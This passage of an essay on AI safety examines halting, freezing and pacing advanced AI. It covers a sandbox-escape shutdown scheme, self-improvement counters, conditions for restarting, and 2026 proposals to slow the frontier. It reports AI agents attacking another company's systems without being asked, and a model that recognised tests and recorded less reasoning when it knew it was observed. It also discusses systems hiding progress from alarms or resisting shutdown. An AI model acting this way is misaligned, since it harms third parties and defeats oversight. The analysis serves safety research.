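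Conitzer also objects that the designers may overlook a dangerous ability and provide no way out for it. The AI may still shut itself down in time if it first develops an ability that they did foresee, but that would be luck. He also worries that the operators may restart the AI with a stronger inner sandbox after each shutdown, which would gradually remove the safety margin. Suppose the way out requires an ability of 60 on some scale and real danger begins at 100. If the operators raise the requirement by 10 after each shutdown, the margin is gone after four shutdowns. Programmers who raise the improvements counter's limit after every false alarm make the same mistake.

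The last problem is that people might depend on a very capable AI for years before it worked out how to shut itself down. They could go back to an older model, but if a widely published discovery had made the shutdown possible, the older model might be able to use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve.

He also sets out assumptions under which the method would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI. For every dangerous combination of abilities:

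1. A lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. People build an AI between those two levels and finish evaluating it before they try anything more capable.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building more capable AIs.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but Conitzer regards them as strong and lists them mainly to show how much has to go right. A hard takeoff would break the second assumption, because the AI could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone finished evaluating it. It might still press the button, but the safety of everyone outside would then depend on the third assumption alone.

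## Why halting and freezing are not a complete plan

Even if all of Conitzer's assumptions hold, people end up with a switched-off AI and have to decide what to do next. An improvements counter that worked perfectly would lead to the same decision. The argument that halting and freezing are not enough comes largely from Yudkowsky himself:

1. A takeoff becomes possible once a system has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting itself, whether its goals are good or bad.
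2. A halt or a freeze preserves whatever goals the system has.
3. A halt ends some day, because the owners restart the system or somebody else builds a similar one.
4. The restarted system is as dangerous as before unless people have changed it in the meantime.

If all of this is right, a halt is worth only as much as the work people do while it lasts.

### Ability can outrun goals

Not everybody accepts the first step. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) reports two opposite views. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with at least the broad abilities of a person.) Mark Waser argued that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation, so Friendly AI is more or less inevitable, which would make a halt unnecessary. Hugo de Garis thought that a mind far above ours would almost certainly not care about us, much as people exploit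 less intelligent creatures. In that case, a halt would help only if it were permanent. Halting to work on an AI's goals makes sense if good goals are possible but not automatic, which is roughly what Goertzel and Pitt believe.

The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Waser's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked another company's systems and were skilled enough to break in. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Ability and goals are probably not fully independent, since a model that understands people better can also follow their instructions better, but in this incident the agents' ability was well ahead of their alignment.

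If a later takeoff would be faster, as Yudkowsky expected, a long halt could make matters worse by stopping AI research while chip production continues. If the same budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, a project that restarts after ten years can run the same program on 32 times as much. Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, alongside the ethical theory, before there is so much infrastructure that people who care little about ethics can succeed by brute force. A long halt would therefore have to cover hardware too, or allow enough progress on goals to outweigh the extra computing power.

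### When a halt is enough

Preserving a system's goals can be useful. A stored copy of a flawed system doesn't change while people study it, and a frozen system with acceptable goals can't lose them by rewriting itself. Problems arise when people want the system to do more than it safely can.

With a weak system, this may never happen. Suppose RSIS, Yudkowsky's imaginary program, finds one good trick overnight, makes 50,000 improvements and suspends itself. The programmers come in, see what happened, reset the count and carry on. RSIS was never close to being capable of serious harm, so the halt was all they needed, and nobody had to solve the problem of Friendly AI. If they had disliked what they found, they could have halted the program permanently by deleting it.

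80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) applies the same idea to the whole field. Companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow, and people could keep using today's models as they do now while researchers found new uses for them in science and medicine. thezvi, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's strategy, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

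Halting and freezing a system works only if the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever its goals, with some margin for better scaffolds and more copies, and if nobody uses it to build a stronger one. A company with a program that plans parcel routes can easily meet both conditions. A leading AI laboratory is under much more pressure to continue, and not all of it is commercial. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this would expect a great many people to die because of a permanent halt, and would have a reason to end it even without rivals.

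### Conditions for restarting

Suppose a flaw in a system's goals creates a 10 percent chance of disaster every time the system goes through a burst of self-improvement. A circuit breaker halts it after each burst, and the owners restart it unchanged. After five bursts, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41 percent

This is true no matter how long the system was switched off between bursts. With the same circuit breaker, if the work done during each halt halved the risk of the next burst, the total risk would be 18 percent after five bursts and would stay below 20 percent however many followed.

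The owners therefore need a condition for restarting that depends on this work. Yudkowsky came closest to one when he described an ideal state in which nothing the programmers could do would significantly improve the chance of Friendliness, and no feasible test was likely to reveal a catastrophic error. But this condition depends on what the programmers can think of, so a team with few ideas and poor tests would meet it early. He also thought the programmers could not run the tests without the AI's help, which means relying on the system they are trying to check.

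A more recent proposal is the safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to approve. He also warns that auditors might block development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and give an adversary time to get ahead.

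OpenAI's Astra is an example of the difficulty. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Good behaviour in tests is therefore a weak condition by itself. It would be better to require staff to explain what caused the jump. If they have changed the system's goals, they should also have correctly predicted, in writing, how its behaviour would change. Meeting these conditions would not prove that the goals are safe, but failure would be clearer than under a condition such as "adequate safeguards", which is hard to fail when the company decides what is adequate.

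Someone who gains nothing from the restart should also have to approve it. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them. These evaluators could fill this role if they had the power to refuse a restart. thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

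The simplest condition is a date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow over time. Such a rule applies to every frontier model whether or not anything alarming has happened, so it needs no trigger and has no detection delay. However, the wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything useful by then.

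### A makeshift safeguard

Yudkowsky called the plain-code counter "only a makeshift safeguard", but he wanted it in every self-improving system. Although it is a poor substitute for giving an AI sound goals, it is much better than nothing and takes little effort to add. He thought that an AI with even a basic goal of Friendliness, a way to treat that goal as open to correction, and a counter linked to a save-and-shutdown would have "a nonzero chance" of getting through a hard takeoff safely, even if the takeoff started the next day.

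He described this minimal version as only a quarter of a controlled ascent system, and even a full controlled ascent would have made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous". He also hoped that adding the counter would be a first step for projects that had not yet thought about the problem.

A small calculation shows why a halt can be worth having and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose that the alarm comes in time with probability 0.8, that the stop then works with probability 0.7, and that the time gained yields a solution with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration and come from no source. The chance that everything works is

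0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168, or about 17 percent

| Improvement | Chance that everything works |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The alarm always comes in time | 21% |
| The stop always works | 24% |
| Both the alarm and the stop are perfect | 30% |
| The chance of a solution doubles to 0.6 | 34% |

With these numbers, doubling the chance of finding a solution raises the chance of success more than perfecting both the alarm and the stop. Other numbers could change that order, but a halt can never succeed more often than people find a solution in the time it gives them.

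The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. A system clever enough to hide its progress from the alarm might also be good at resisting the stop, so it would be wrong to treat the two as independent. The result also leaves out the chance that the system's goals would have been fine without any halt. If that chance were 50 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.168, or about 58 percent.

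People who trust a safeguard too much can cancel its benefit by taking more risks. In the example, the halt prevents about a sixth of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If it makes people feel safe enough to increase the number of dangerous runs by 20 percent, the expected number of disasters returns to almost exactly what it was without the halt (1.2 × 0.83 ≈ 1). If they double the number of runs, they can expect about two-thirds more disasters than before the halt was installed.

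Rules that require a halt after bad results can also leave people less informed. Westover points out that if regulators blocked only dangerous releases, companies would have a reason to release fewer models to the public and to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly. Outsiders would know less about what the best systems can do, and might feel safer than they should. A frozen model's good test results can similarly mislead people, because they provide no information about the successor the model is helping to build.

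### Goals without a guarantee

A wider plan needs a way to give an AI good goals and a way to check that it has them. Ideally, the check would be a mathematical proof, but Goertzel and Pitt think this is probably out of reach. It would require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that nobody can guarantee Friendliness, and aim instead to make it significantly more likely than not.

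They would give the AI explicit top-level goals and have people teach it ethics through experience. In a shared virtual world, for instance, a human player would reward or reproach the AI's character and explain why, starting with practical matters such as sharing and only later moving on to abstract ideas of justice. They admit that an AI may not pursue the goals it is explicitly given.

Goertzel and Pitt also want the early stages of self-improvement to be relatively slow, with close human involvement. RSIS may make 50,000 changes before anybody has to look at it, whereas they would have the AI consult people and other AIs as it changes itself. They accept that consulting them could slow the AI's progress. Teachers would have more chance to notice a goal going wrong while the system was still weak enough to correct.

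Their proposal is vaguer than the counter because they do not say how slow is slow enough or how to measure speed. It also depends on the AI having a strong built-in wish to consult others, so part of its goals must be right from the start, as in Yudkowsky's cooperative halt. They also propose a community of AIs that correct any member that starts to behave badly, but they concede that this would fail if one member went through a hard takeoff. A circuit breaker could therefore support their approach by enforcing the slow start it depends on.

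### What a year or two would buy

The idea of pausing AI became prominent with an open letter in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to align a dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them.

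In September 2026 he called on companies to slow down rather than halt. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more careful day-to-day operation.

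The steps announced so far would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. If this rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it throughout the takeoff. Its six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly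 too low. All of these are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching the critical level of ability will take six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks.

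How much an extra year or two would help depends mostly on how hard the problem is. To take another invented example, if researchers had a 30 percent chance of solving it in any given year, two extra years would give them a 51 percent chance. If the chance were 5 percent a year, two years would give them about 10 percent, and even ten years would give them only about 40 percent. Lifland does not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research, and he would want many years.

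In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that his company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi says Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. The criticism is fair, because a company that promises to stop if it changes its mind should be able to describe what would change it.

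### If no project leaps ahead

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks a sudden takeoff inside one project is unlikely. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which other people copy, buy or match. AI would then become more capable across the economy, without any single system getting far ahead of the rest. In that case, a counter inside one program guards against a rare event, and ordinary institutions such as law, contracts, liability and competition matter more.

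So far, the industry looks more like Hanson's picture in one respect, since several companies are within months of one another. But progress can be widely shared and still be too fast for ordinary institutions. If every leading laboratory doubled its pace of research at once, none would pull ahead of the others, but a court case or a new law would still often take years.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on a related assumption called approximate continuity. The company expects no large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. Its researchers can then find problems in one generation of models and adjust their methods before the next, slightly more capable one. The assumption ties progress to inputs rather than time, so progress could still be very fast if AI did much of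 the research.

A jump detector would be useful to a company with such a plan because it tests the assumption the plan depends on. If ability jumped without a matching increase in inputs, methods that worked on the last model might not work on the new one, and the company would have a good reason to halt. The halt would then be one part of a plan that already includes other safety work.

### Developers who do not halt

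Yudkowsky's 2001 design is for one project and offers little protection if another project continues. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, considered the Singularity Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky had written that he would expect any AI regulations from Congress to be completely unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that an AI's owners, not its researchers, would choose its values. A corporation would choose profit, and a government political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to bring about regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

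He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost five billion dollars, which only wealthy organisations could own. This was a good forecast, and so was his view of who would be in charge, since executives decided what to pause in 2026. His criticism also applies to the counter, because the programmer who presses the button to validate improvements works for somebody who may want the system to keep running. But regulation would not remove the technical problem, because an agency that had to approve an AI's values would need a way to check them, just as the programmers do.

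Rivals can overtake a company that halts alone, and 80,000 Hours adds that each week's delay may also cost it customers, investors and researchers.

A universal ban would avoid this, but Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to agree on one. Once a breakthrough convinced the public that human-level AI was near, some countries would press ahead for the benefits while diplomats negotiated. Before such a breakthrough, nobody could say precisely what to ban. A workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on tests that would distinguish progress towards AGI from ordinary useful software. Goertzel and Pitt also thought a failed ban could be far riskier than none, because it would leave development to the countries least concerned with ethics. A secret AI project, unlike a nuclear test, would be very hard to detect from abroad.

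Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute's successor, have nevertheless proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people would keep access to current, safe AI. Verification is an important part of the proposal because the parties do not trust one another.

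The proposal is more plausible now than it would have been in 2012, because the leading systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. This advantage may not last. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a developer could train a forbidden system with about a thousandth of the original computation. A limit on the size of training runs would gradually stop working, which is a good reason to restrict the research as well. An agreement also leaves the restart problem unsolved, since somebody would still have to judge when development was safe.

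Politics was the more immediate obstacle in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, while China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far less than a shared halt.

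To deal with China, Amodei would combine cooperation on safety with restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Westover estimates the American lead at several months. He thinks it is larger than it looks because much of China's progress draws on American work, which means an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat. He also argues that pausing now is more convincing to others than promising to stop once the situation becomes dangerous.

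In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He would rather adjust the speed of development according to how well institutions are coping, although he admits that nobody has yet worked out what this would mean in practice. His objection is strong against a country that merely waits while its lead shrinks. But a country that used the pause to develop a reliable way of checking an AI's goals might resume with a smaller lead over its rivals and still be safer than before.
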